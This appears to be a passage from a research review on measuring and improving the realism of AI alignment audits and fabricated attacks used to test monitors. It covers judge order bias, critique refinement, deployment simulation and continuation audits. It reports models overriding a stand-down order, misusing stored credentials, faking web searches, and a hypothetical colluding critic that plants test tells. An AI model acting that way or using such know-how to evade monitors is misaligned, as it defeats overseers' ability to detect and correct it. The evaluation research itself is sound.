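Kissane and colleagues compared the win rate with two older measures. For the first, Sonnet 4.5 rated each audit on its own from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). For the second, Sonnet 4.5 looked for places where the target said it was being tested. By all three measures, real resources made the audits more realistic.

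The single ratings bunched around a few values, while the win rate changed gradually, so small improvements to an audit are more likely to show up in the win rate. The researchers found the win rate the most useful measure for improving audits step by step, but they still advise using several measures.

Stated awareness can rank models differently from the win rate. In one experiment by Ahlqvist and colleagues, each model was first the target of about 150 standard Petri audits and then judged them against real transcripts:

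| Model | Stated awareness, from 0% (none) to 100% | Realism win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19% | 3% |

Haiku often voices suspicion during audits, more than the other two models, but it is the worst of the three at identifying an audit paired with a real transcript, and usually picks the wrong one. Opus voices less suspicion but recognises nearly every audit in the pairs. A developer who relied on stated awareness would have drawn the wrong conclusion about which model could tell tests from real use.

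A later method for making audits more realistic raised Haiku's win rate to 83%, which counts as progress on this metric even though it moved the score further from 50%.

### One fake among many real transcripts

Kissane and colleagues also tried showing the judge a set of transcripts that included only one audit and asking it to find the audit. The tester can adjust the difficulty by changing the number of transcripts, since a random guess has a 1 in 2 chance of being right with two transcripts and a 1 in 20 chance with 20. The researchers later dropped this version.

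Length was a practical problem. A single agent session can be very long, and several together often exceeded what the judge could read at once or used up the researchers' quota.

The other reason was that the judge could find the audit without recognising it as one. The real transcripts came from narrow sources and resembled each other, so the judge could pick the odd one out. In a test with chats, it pointed out that the audit was much longer than the rest. Most WildChat conversations are short, so the length indicated that the transcript came from somewhere else. It was little evidence that the transcript was a test, because many real conversations are long and many evaluations are short.

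A judge that sees one pair at a time can detect that one transcript is longer, but it can't determine which length is typical of real sessions because it has no other transcripts for comparison. A trained classifier would immediately detect the difference, so a tester who uses one has to match the lengths beforehand.

### The August 2026 critique

Menon's August 2026 critique questions the judge's consistency and the meaning of the resulting scores. Menon made ten audits with Petri, five about shutdown and five in which the target discovers that software is monitoring its actions. The shutdown audits used the rewritten story from Kissane and colleagues, with extra instructions to include typing errors, casual language and routine clutter such as disk-space warnings. The reference sample was ten technical conversations from WildChat. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 judged every pair in both orders,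 three times each, for 300 comparisons per scenario.

The order effect of 30 to 43 points for Sonnet 4.5 and 7 to 9 points for Opus 4.5 comes from this experiment, in which audits won more often when they came second. Sonnet wrote that one audit "reads like a carefully constructed evaluation" when it came first, but that it reflected "a genuine research implementation" when it came second. The effect was just as clear for Sonnet when the auditor used the library of real resources.

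Other model judges are also sensitive to the order of the answers they compare. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), three small or mid-sized models compared 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders, and between 25% and 76% of the verdicts were inconsistent.

Showing both orders stops the bias from favouring one side, but the bias still affects the score. Suppose a judge always recognises an audit shown first, but takes it for real 40% of the time when it is shown second. The average over both orders is 20%, all of it due to the order. In general, the average can't be lower than half the gap between the two orders. For Opus 4.5, half the gap is 3.5 to 4.5 points, which is most of its win rate of 4.4% to 7%. For Sonnet 4.5, it is 15 to 21.5 points of a win rate of 28% to 45%.

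Menon also found that the same judges were far better at recognising the audits one at a time than in pairs. Each judge rated each transcript on its own three times, on a scale from 0 to 10. Menon averaged the ratings and checked how often an audit's average was higher than a real transcript's. It never was, so the separate ratings implied a win rate of 0%. In pairs, with the order balanced, the judges chose the audit in 28% to 45% of cases (Sonnet) and 4.4% to 7% (Opus).

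Averaging may explain some of the gap. Suppose an audit gets ratings of 2, 3 and 7, and a real conversation gets 6, 9 and 9. The audit loses on average, 4 to 8, but if single ratings were compared, it would win one of the nine possible pairings, 7 against 6. A paired verdict is likewise a single, noisy judgment. Still, noise alone is unlikely to explain a 45% win rate when the averages never overlap.

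Separate ratings can also be biased. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found that models scoring against a written list of options tend to prefer options in particular positions. Menon asked for a number on a plain scale, which may have avoided this.

Menon leaves open whether pairs or separate ratings better capture the awareness that matters. For a discriminator test, the choice depends more on what the judge can do than on which question is more natural. When Sonnet rated transcripts separately, it placed every real one above every audit, an AUROC of 1. The transcripts therefore contained enough information to separate the two groups, and a monitor of similar ability might use it. A 45% win rate in pairs would have wrongly suggested that the audits were almost indistinguishable from real conversations.

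Menon acknowledges that the experiment was small. It covered two scenarios, ten audits, ten real conversations and two judges from one company, with one combination of auditor and target. WildChat also consists of chatbot conversations, whereas the audits show an agent using tools. This difference could have made the separate ratings easier to get right, and the two groups' ratings might have overlapped if the reference sample had been real agent sessions. Kissane and colleagues did find that Sonnet 4.5 gave very low ratings to some real Claude Code sessions.

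Menon also changed the judge's instructions to say only that one transcript was real and the other synthetic, without mentioning a test of the assistant's behaviour. Menon thought this was closer to how suspicion arises spontaneously, but it means the figures aren't exactly comparable with those from the original metric.

The rise from 4.6% to 32.8% is still evidence that real resources made the judge less certain, but because of the order bias, 32.8% may overstate how often the audits would deceive a more careful judge. If the judge saw each order equally often, an overall score of 4.6% means the scores for the two orders differed by at most 9 points, so the bias can have had little effect on the crude audits. It can have a larger effect when the judge is unsure. In a pilot run, Menon had Opus 4.5 judge 50 pairs with shutdown and monitoring audits made from the same kind of resources. The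 audits came second each time, which is the favoured position, and Opus never chose one.

Menon recommends balancing the order of presentation and using the win rate only alongside other measures of realism.

### Judges, formats and circular rankings

In a study that appeared the next month, Ahlqvist and colleagues balanced the order of the paired transcripts and checked what else in the procedure affected the score. They gave the judge each transcript as raw data, with the conversation, system prompt and tool definitions in separate blocks. Putting the system prompt before the conversation instead of after it changed the win rates, especially for Opus 4.7, but not which audits came out as more realistic overall.

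The researchers also swapped judges, so that GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judged those of GPT-5.5. The win rates and the ranking of some methods for making audits changed, but the combination of the researchers' two methods scored highest with either judge. Comparisons between methods therefore seem more reliable than the percentages. The researchers checked their measure of stated awareness against human ratings of 65 transcripts, but they did not check the win rate this way.

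Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested whether the win rate measures a single quality. If it does, audits that look more realistic than others in a direct comparison should also do better against real sessions. The test compared standard Petri audits with audits that ran the target inside the real Claude Code software, with Opus 4.7 as target and judge. The judge preferred the audits with the real software in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but against the original sessions those audits won 13.6% of pairs, while the standard ones won 15.8%.

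The last two figures rest on about 500 judgments each, so a difference of 2.2 points is well within sampling error and the averages alone don't establish a contradiction. But the researchers found 13 circular rankings among 250 comparisons of individual tasks. In all 13, the audit with the real software beat the standard audit in both presentation orders but lost to the original session in both, while the standard audit beat the original in one order and lost in the other. The judge's preference for one position may therefore have contributed to these circles. Transcripts can also be realistic in different respects, such as the wording of the user's messages or the output of the tools, and a judge may weigh these differently depending on which transcript it is comparing against. A developer choosing between two ways of fabricating attacks should therefore compare each with genuine examples,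 because comparing them only with each other may favour the less realistic one.

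## Using a discriminator to make scenarios more realistic

Developers can use a discriminator's output to train the model that writes scenarios, or run the discriminator on several drafts and keep the one it classifies as real. Researchers have tried both methods on simulated audits. Developers could also use them to fabricate attacks, and would face the same problems.

### Models trained to write like users

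The companion study of chat audits started with the user's messages, since a model may recognise a test from a message that no person would write. The researchers built generators, which turn a description of a message into the message itself:

1. They took the first user message from many WildChat conversations.
2. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write a short description of each message. One describes a user who wants discussion questions for a lesson, in a language other than English. The real message asks, in clumsy English, for questions in Tagalog.
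3. They trained a base model to reproduce each message from its description. A base model has learned to continue all kinds of text but has had no training as an assistant.

They trained one generator on 200,000 of these pairs and another on 20,000. For a third, they put many pairs as examples in the prompt of another base model, without training it further.

Claude Opus 4.5 then had to pick the real message from pairs that each contained a generated message and one of 100 real messages the generators had not seen. It mistook messages from all three generators for real ones far more often than messages from Haiku, even when Haiku had many examples to copy. On 45 requests from coding sessions, which differ from most WildChat messages, every generator wrote less convincing messages and followed the descriptions less closely.

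The researchers gave the third generator to an auditor as a tool for 50 audits about sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The auditor could describe a message, request several versions and send one of them. The tool made the opening messages more convincing, but not the audits as a whole. The auditor still chose what each message was about, so the harmful subject and tidy storyline still revealed that the audits were fabricated.

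### A generator and a discriminator trained against each other

The same researchers also tried to train a generator directly against a discriminator, the idea behind generative adversarial networks. Both models started as copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. In each round, the generator wrote messages from descriptions, the discriminator estimated the probability D that each was real, and the generator received a reward of log D. The discriminator then trained on a mixture of real and generated messages.

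In theory this can produce perfect fakes. If the mixture is half real and half generated, the best possible discriminator gives a message x the probability

D(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + g(x)),

where p(x) is how often real users write x and g(x) is how often the generator does. For a message that is three times as common among real users, D is 3/4. Only when the two frequencies match for every message is D always 1/2, so that the discriminator can do no better than chance.

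The training was unstable and never converged. In this method generally, the generator can get the highest reward by repeating whatever the current discriminator classifies as real, then switching to something else once the discriminator learns to detect it. The researchers soon gave up, partly because their other generators were good enough and partly because single messages no longer seemed to be the main problem. They think the method might work with much more effort, so this brief failure is only weak evidence against it.

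### Critique and selection at every step

A discriminator can also intervene while an audit is running. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) introduced a classifier that reads each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the action looks implausible. Together with more detailed scenario instructions, the classifier reduced Claude models' stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. The classifier alone reduced it by 37%.

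Ahlqvist and colleagues call their own method critique refinement. It uses copies of the target as critic and selector, on the theory that the target knows best what looks like a test to it. Each time the auditor is about to act, for example by sending a user message or a tool result, the procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor drafts the action.
2. A copy of the target reads the conversation so far and the draft, and explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
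3. The auditor writes a new version.
4. Another copy of the target sees both versions and picks the one that looks more like real use. The winner becomes the champion.
5. The critic and the auditor work on the champion again, for a fixed number of rounds.
6. If several such chains run in parallel, their champions meet in a knockout tournament.
7. The auditor sends the overall winner to the target and continues with no record of the other drafts or the critiques.

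With N chains and I rounds of revision, each action takes N(1 + I) drafts, NI critiques and N(1 + I) − 1 comparisons. The main experiment used four chains and two rounds, so each action took 12 + 8 + 11 = 31 model calls, compared with one in an ordinary audit. The procedure randomises the order of the two versions in each comparison, so an order bias like the one Menon found would add noise to the selection but wouldn't favour the old or the new version.

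The researchers ran 149 scenarios on each of four targets, and each target then judged its own audits against 40 real transcripts. The costs are estimates for an efficient version of the software; the researchers' own runs cost more.

| Target | Win rate, standard audit | Win rate, refined audit | Cost, standard audit | Cost, refined audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
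| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

The refined audits cost 18 to 29 times as much and were 1.6 to 6 times as likely to pass for real, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still identified more than nine in ten as audits. Targets also voiced less suspicion during the refined audits, and human ratings of 65 transcripts were consistent with this. A comparison by scenario counted the transcripts that no judge model had flagged as unaware. The refined audits had fewer of these in 31 scenarios, more in 4 and the same number in 17.

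Most of the gain comes from repeated criticism. On Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of criticism in a single chain raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while up to eight parallel drafts without criticism hardly changed it. A critique identifies a specific flaw for the next draft to remove, whereas parallel drafts are likely to share the auditor's usual flaws. How the selector chose between versions mattered less. After four rounds, the win rate was 30% with pairwise comparison and 29% to 37% when each version was scored separately.

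### Running the target inside real coding software

The second technique, which Ahlqvist and colleagues call DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), runs the target inside a coding tool that developers use: Claude Code for Anthropic's models, Codex CLI for OpenAI's and Gemini CLI for Google's. The tool supplies its own system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders, so these parts are real rather than simulated. DISH intercepts the traffic between the tool and the model, so the auditor can still write the user's messages and invent the results of the target's commands.

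On 24 coding scenarios (12 originals and a rewording of each), DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 21% on Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% on GPT-5.5. The gains on the other three targets were one or two points and not statistically significant. Critique refinement on top of DISH gave the highest win rate for every target, although the rate for GPT-5.5 was still only 9%.

A judge might rate a transcript as realistic only because its system prompt is authentic. To check this, the researchers removed the system prompts, tool definitions and reminders from the transcripts and ran the comparison again. DISH still beat the standard audits for most targets. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, the advantage disappeared, so the judge had been responding to the software's own text. This part of the improvement would make no difference to a monitor that reads only an agent's actions, because the monitor would not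 see that text.

Most of the 24 scenarios involve high stakes, such as a chance for the target to copy itself to an outside server, so a judge can recognise them by subject. The judge can't do this with the re-creations of 50 ordinary Claude Code tasks. In the strictest version, the judge compares each re-creation with the original session for the same task, and both transcripts stop before the user's second message. Critique refinement raised the win rate by 11 to 26 points on the four Claude targets, and DISH raised it by 6 to 16 points on three of them. But neither technique alone brought the win rate to 20% on Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8, and using both was not reliably better than using the stronger one.

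The re-creations did better against sessions about other tasks, where refined audits won 33% of pairs on Sonnet 4.6 and 27% on Opus 4.8. Pairs matched by task are the more demanding test because they leave the judge little to compare except the simulated environment. When the tasks differ, which one sounds more natural may also affect the judge's choice.

Whether DISH helped on these tasks also depended on the auditor. With Opus 4.7 as the target, DISH raised the win rate from 9% to 16% when GPT-5.4 was the auditor, but lowered it from 22% to 13% when Opus 4.7 was also the auditor.

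### Drift from the intended test

An auditor can make a scenario about sabotage look more like everyday work by leaving out the opportunity for sabotage. A discriminator that scores only realism would reward this omission.

To keep audits on task, Ahlqvist and colleagues told the critic not to contradict the scenario's instructions, reminded the auditor of them on every turn, and told both halfway through each audit to get on with the test. Judge models rated how well each audit carried out its instructions, from 0 to 1. This adherence score still fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on GPT-5.5, but fell only modestly on the other three targets.

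To find the cause, they took ten scenarios that were especially prone to drift and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Adherence recovered only when Opus was the critic. About 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques mentioned the scenario's specific goal, compared with 49% of Opus's. Opus also refused more often to help with high-stakes actions, which left those actions less realistic but closer to the instructions. GPT-5.5 sometimes gave the auditor a finished rewrite, and the researchers suspected that the auditor was pasting it in, but forbidding such rewrites did not help.

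Drift does not explain the whole gain in realism. In scenarios where adherence fell by no more than half a point on the original ten-point scale, refined audits still had higher win rates than standard ones. But those may be the scenarios that were easiest to make realistic, and the researchers had no human ratings of adherence to check the judges against.

The equivalent failure for a fabricated attack would be an edit so harmless that the monitor is right to ignore it. The edit would score very high on realism, and the developer might count it as an attack the monitor missed. Someone has to confirm that each refined attack would still do the harm it is meant to represent.

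### Changes in the behaviour elicited

Judges also rated the behaviour of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as more concerning in refined audits than in standard ones, and that of GPT-5.5 as less concerning. The audits changed in much the same way for the three targets that the researchers examined in detail, becoming less blunt, building up more slowly and running longer. The share that used all 30 turns rose from 18% to 72% on GPT-5.5 and from 9% to 38% on Sonnet 4.6.

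In one scenario, the more realistic audit exposed a weakness in Sonnet 4.6 that the standard audit had missed. The target is the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the standard audit, the system prompt made this explicit, and Sonnet refused nine times. In the refined audit, the prompt read like ordinary shop software and the user asked for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet searched the catalogue, returned a ranked list of sellers, and concluded one turn later that it should have refused. GPT-5.5 refused throughout.

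Another scenario puts the target in charge of monitoring emissions at a power station. In the standard audit, GPT-5.5 found evidence of false reporting, alerted the regulator and later overrode an order to stand down. In the refined audit, emissions were within the permitted limits, nobody gave such an order and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left the rest to management. It got a better score, but the refined audit didn't test whether it would still override an order to stand down.

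Both changes could look like effects of evaluation awareness, where the target behaves differently because it no longer suspects a test. But in the power station scenario, the missing order is enough to explain the change. To isolate the effect of suspicion, a tester would have to keep the temptation the same and change only the details that reveal the test. Critique refinement doesn't do this.

Anthropic had encountered a milder form of this problem with its classifier. In more realistic audits, honeypots came later and were surrounded by routine material, and some targets never noticed them. A target that overlooks a chance to misbehave gets the same score as one that notices it and declines.

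Real materials can weaken a test too, even without a discriminator. In *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues gave auditors a real codebase to draw on when testing whether models cheat at impossible programming tasks. They tested four pairings of auditor and target, with 20 audits per pairing in each condition. In two pairings, the average cheating score fell from 4.8 to 1.3 and from 3.9 to 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, while ratings of realism rose. The other two pairings had almost no cheating even without the codebase. Kissane and colleagues had found no significant change in cheating when they provided real resources, but when Slater and colleagues used the same library of resources, cheating fell in three of four pairings.

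One possible reason is that a fixed codebase limits the auditor's freedom to build a tempting situation. Scores rose when auditors instead received a short summary of a benchmark for the same kind of cheating, which supports the idea that the auditor's skill matters. A low rate of misbehaviour in a realistic audit may therefore mean that the target is honest, that the auditor set a poor trap, or both.

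### Scores from material not used in the selection

If a developer picks the scenario with the highest realism score from several, that score will be too high, because it is partly due to luck. Suppose nine scenarios all have a true win rate of 10%, and each is compared with 20 real transcripts. If the verdicts are independent, the highest of the nine scores will be about 21% on average.

Ahlqvist and colleagues ran into this when they checked whether their money would be better spent on more attempts. They gave the auditor 235 turns instead of 30 and let it go back and retry, which typically produced between five and nine versions of each audit. They compared each version with ten WildChat conversations and ten Claude Code sessions. They used half of the real transcripts of each kind to choose the most realistic version and the other half to score it, then averaged the result over all 63,504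 such splits.

| Audits | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.9% | 2.0% |
| Best of several versions, scored on the transcripts used to choose it | 25.8% | 4.6% |
| Best of several versions, scored on held-out transcripts | 17.6% | 1.6% |
| Critique refinement | 27.8% | 5.9% |

The apparent gain from choosing the best version was due entirely to luck on Opus 4.8, but about half of the gain was real on Sonnet 4.6. Without held-out transcripts, extra attempts on Sonnet would have seemed nearly as good as critique refinement.

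Critique refinement avoids this error because the critic and selector never see the real transcripts used for scoring. But the critic, the selector and the final judge are all the same model, so the auditor could learn to produce audits that look real to that model but still contain signs of fabrication it misses. Using a different judge partly tests for this. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 judged each other's audits, both techniques still beat the standard audits. A trained classifier would be a harder test because it could detect, for instance, how many refined audits stop at exactly 30 turns.

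The method also has no natural stopping point, since its instructions tell the auditor to keep revising a draft even when it already looks real. This may help explain how an earlier version raised Haiku 4.5's win rate from above 50% to 83%.

The right goal may not be exactly 50% either. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, had a judge compare ten real coding sessions with 30 other real sessions. A third of those 30 contained misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone would not give an audit away. The ten sessions won 43% of the pairs, and audits invented from scratch won 29%. A developer using that judge and those transcripts should aim for about 43%, though ten sessions give only a rough estimate. Without this comparison, a developer might keep refining scenarios that the judge already rates like real sessions.

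### A target that helps design its own test

In critique refinement, the model under test advises the auditor and chooses what it will later see. Ahlqvist and colleagues acknowledge that this could allow the model to collude, a possibility they did not explore. They saw no sign of reasoning about collusion in their experiments, and expect that collusion would be discoverable in current and near-future models.

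A colluding critic could recommend a harmless-looking detail, such as an unusual file name, that other copies of the model would recognise as a sign of a test. The selector could then prefer drafts that contain it, and the judge could rate the finished audit as realistic. The target would detect the test without mentioning it. The win rate and the measure of stated awareness would both improve, even though the audit had become useless.

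The risk is greatest for monitors that might cooperate with the system they watch, which are also the ones that most need realistic tests. A developer could have an unrelated model critique and select the fabricated attacks. That model might miss some tells that the monitor would notice, but it would have less reason to plant new ones. In the GPT-5.5 experiment, an outside critic also kept the audits closer to their purpose.

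## Test scenarios built from records of real use

A developer can keep the beginning of a real conversation and let a model continue it, instead of polishing an invented scenario. The user's messages, the files and the earlier tool results are then real, so most of the remaining signs of fabrication will be in the continuation or where it joins the original.

### Deployment simulation

In June 2026, OpenAI published a method of this kind for predicting how often a new model will misbehave after its release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) set out the steps in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

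1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. Keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Have an automated auditor search the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Have a grading model count each known kind of misbehaviour. Its share of the responses is the forecast.
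5. After the release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. The last step is a transfer test like those on planted bugs.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. OpenAI's older evaluation, built from real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, got 7 right. But for GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, and in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at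 least 1.5. The second result makes the simulation look better than it is, because an assumption of no change has to be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows beforehand which categories they will be.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate responses in its own conversations. Because the model and the kind of conversation were the same, any gap beyond sampling error had to come from how the simulation ran the model. Those gaps accounted for most of the large errors, and without them the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software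 for generating responses differed from the software that serves users, and they have since changed theirs.

### Whether models can tell the simulation from real traffic

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2 both to produce the conversations and to judge them. First, a fresh copy of the model read each conversation and classified it as real use or an evaluation. Second, a monitor searched the reasoning behind each response for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment evaluation. Third, a check looked for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the model.

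Williams and colleagues report these rates:

| Source of the conversations | Classified as an evaluation | Explicit statement in the reasoning | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (software bugs) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
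| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

From these figures, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) concludes that models "don't seem to be able to distinguish" simulated conversations from real traffic. The copy of the model that classified the conversations had a balanced accuracy of 49.9% in telling the two apart, the average of 5.12% and 94.62%. The comparison with traditional tests is less impressive than it looks, because the model's reasoning suggests that it recognised those tests mainly by their obvious format, such as exam-style questions.

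Real conversations unexpectedly looked slightly more like tests, at 5.38% against 5.12%. With more than 200,000 conversations in each group, that gap is about four standard errors if the conversations are independent, but it would be almost useless to a model trying to tell the two groups apart. Many of the real conversations mistaken for tests came from users who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with schoolwork.

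Yes-or-no answers can understate the difference a model sees between simulated and real conversations. The model might find most simulated conversations slightly more suspicious than real ones but still not call either kind a test. Asking it to rate its suspicion on a scale, or to compare a simulated conversation with a real one, would show this difference.

The experiment was also an easier test of the simulation than a real forecast would be. GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations, so the earlier replies were in its own style. Before a release, the new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and Li and colleagues found that transcripts keep traces of the original model even after another model has rewritten the ending.

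Finally, ordinary conversations dominate the averages. Suppose a simulation is unconvincing only in the 35 conversations out of 100,000 that would lead to calculator hacking. Even if the model classified all 35 as evaluations, the overall share classified that way would rise by at most 0.035 percentage points. A developer who cares about rare and serious attacks would have to measure evaluation awareness separately in the conversations where such attacks could happen.

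### Simulated tool results

Testing a model on a recorded chat requires only a new reply, but a coding agent may issue hundreds of commands, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate each command's result.

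They tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions of OpenAI employees. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, GPT-5.5 took over after the user's last message, and a copy of GPT-5.4 simulated the tools. The simulator could consult four things:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands that needed no outside connection
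- a database of commands and results from other sessions
- read-only access to network services

To check realism, another copy of GPT-5.4 read the shared beginning of a session, then the real and simulated endings in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending in 11.6% of pairs when the simulator had none of these resources and in 49.5% when it had all of them.

This test is more demanding than comparing unrelated sessions because both endings continue the same work. GPT-5.4 wrote one ending and GPT-5.5 the other, so the judge could also have used writing style to tell them apart. That makes its failure more notable, unless a bias toward GPT-5.5's style happened to offset flaws in the tool results. Such offsetting can produce an average near 50%. If the judge were always right about half of the sessions and always wrong about the other half, it would score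 50%, but a classifier that learned to recognise the two kinds of session could separate real from simulated perfectly.

AI agents adjusted the instructions for the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds. Strengthening the judge keeps the simulator from succeeding only because the judge is weak, but the final score is fair only if it is measured on held-out sessions.

The researchers also ran a second check that did not depend on a judge. When GPT-5.4 redid its own sessions with simulated tools, it misbehaved about as often as it had in the real ones ("just about, within error bars", in OpenAI's words). OpenAI has since used the method on a newer model, Astra. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

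### What the records leave out

Deployment simulation could supply material for testing monitors, in addition to forecasts. At the predicted rate for GPT-5.4, 100,000 simulated responses would contain about 200 in which the model lies about its tools. Nobody scripts these lies, so they have none of the signs that give away a staged scenario. But the developer finds them with a grading model, so the collection leaves out any that the grader misses.

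Serious attacks are too rare to test for using records of real use alone. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one. The records provide a realistic setting, but testers still have to add the attack, or at least something that tempts the model to misbehave.

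As Lim and Neo describe it, *LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) replays a real session with an AI agent and appends one request that tests the agent's alignment. Everything before the request is authentic, so the request itself has to be convincing. If a user has spent an hour fixing the layout of a web page and suddenly asks the agent to disable a security log, the change of subject may look suspicious. A single request also can't bring out behaviour that takes several exchanges to develop.

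### Continuation audits

Lim and Neo's own method lets an auditor continue a recorded session for up to three exchanges. They took 100 sessions from SWE-Chat, a public collection of real work with coding agents, and a language model looked for a natural place to cut each one. The auditor then wrote the user's next messages and the tool results, while the target did the work. The judges read the whole transcript but scored only what the target did after the cut.

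The audits tested for overeagerness, which means going further than the user would want. In one scenario, the user only asks questions, and the agent should not change anything. In another, the agent's login fails while a colleague's login is stored in a nearby file. In the third, the agent needs to edit a locked file. There were 900 audits across three target models.

The realism check used 90 audits that continued ten of the sessions. A judge compared each audit, and each of the ten original sessions, with the same 30 other real sessions. The audits won 42% of their pairs and the originals 43%. The originals led by 1.2 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.0 points in their favour to 1.5 points in the audits' favour. Cutting both transcripts to the same length made no difference.

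Comparing each audit with its own source also accounts for differences between sessions. If a real session wins only 25% of its pairs because its user writes in an oddly formal way, a continuation that wins 24% does almost as well as its source.

The targets rarely expressed suspicion either. A scan flagged possible awareness of a test in 5 of the 900 audits, compared with 1 of 100 unaltered sessions. In one of the five, the target wrote that the locked file might be a "test/sandbox mechanism".

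A capable monitor might be harder to fool. The session an audit came from accounts for 92% of the variation in win rates, so the judge was responding mostly to the real beginning. A monitor looking for attacks would concentrate on the part the auditor wrote. Lim and Neo could run a stricter test by showing the judge two endings of the same session, as OpenAI did. When Ahlqvist and colleagues matched pairs by task, Claude judges still recognised most of the re-creations.

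The judge in the continuation study was DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap model that also played the auditor. It judged audits invented from scratch to be real in 29% of pairs. In the experiments of Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 did so in only 2%. The two studies used different scenarios and reference samples, but the gap suggests a stronger judge might find flaws in the continuations too.

### Reference samples that contain real misbehaviour

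Ten of the 30 sessions in Lim and Neo's reference sample contain misbehaviour by a coding agent in real use, four of them at high severity. These ten sessions make it harder for a judge to pick out fabricated sessions just by looking for misbehaviour.

But having misbehaviour in a third of the sample is not enough to remove the shortcut. A judge might always pick the transcript with misbehaviour as the fake, and guess when both or neither contain it. An audit with misbehaviour would then lose to all 20 harmless sessions and win against about five of the ten with misbehaviour, for a win rate of 17%. A harmless session would win against about ten of the 20 harmless sessions and all ten with misbehaviour, for a win rate of 67%. If the tester compared the audit only with the ten sessions that contain misbehaviour, the same judge would have to guess every time, and the audit's win rate would be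 50%.

The actual judge seems to have relied little on the shortcut. Targets got around the lock in 87% to 94% of the locked-file audits, yet these audits scored only 0.9 points below their sources. That may be because unlocking a file looks like routine repair work. An agent that copied customer records to an outside server would stand out more, and the tester would need to compare it with real sessions involving similarly serious harm, which hardly exist.

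The mild scenarios also helped the audits blend in. A beginning taken from real use would not make a high-stakes task, such as those in the sabotage scenarios of Souly and colleagues, look ordinary.

Here too, realism limited what the audits could test. The auditor was instructed to observe and not to push, and in some of the audits about the colleague's login, the target never ran a command that would have revealed it. Targets used the login in only 1% to 6% of these audits, but this low rate reflects missed opportunities as well as restraint.

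### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Private records give the company that holds them a large advantage. To test how well outsiders could forecast without them, OpenAI's researchers repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, whose users had agreed to publication. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. In 64% of comparisons between two OpenAI models, the forecasts were correct about which would misbehave less, while guessing would be correct in 50%.

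*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five OpenAI models, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to separate common failures from very rare ones, but often not enough to tell whether a new model is better than the last.

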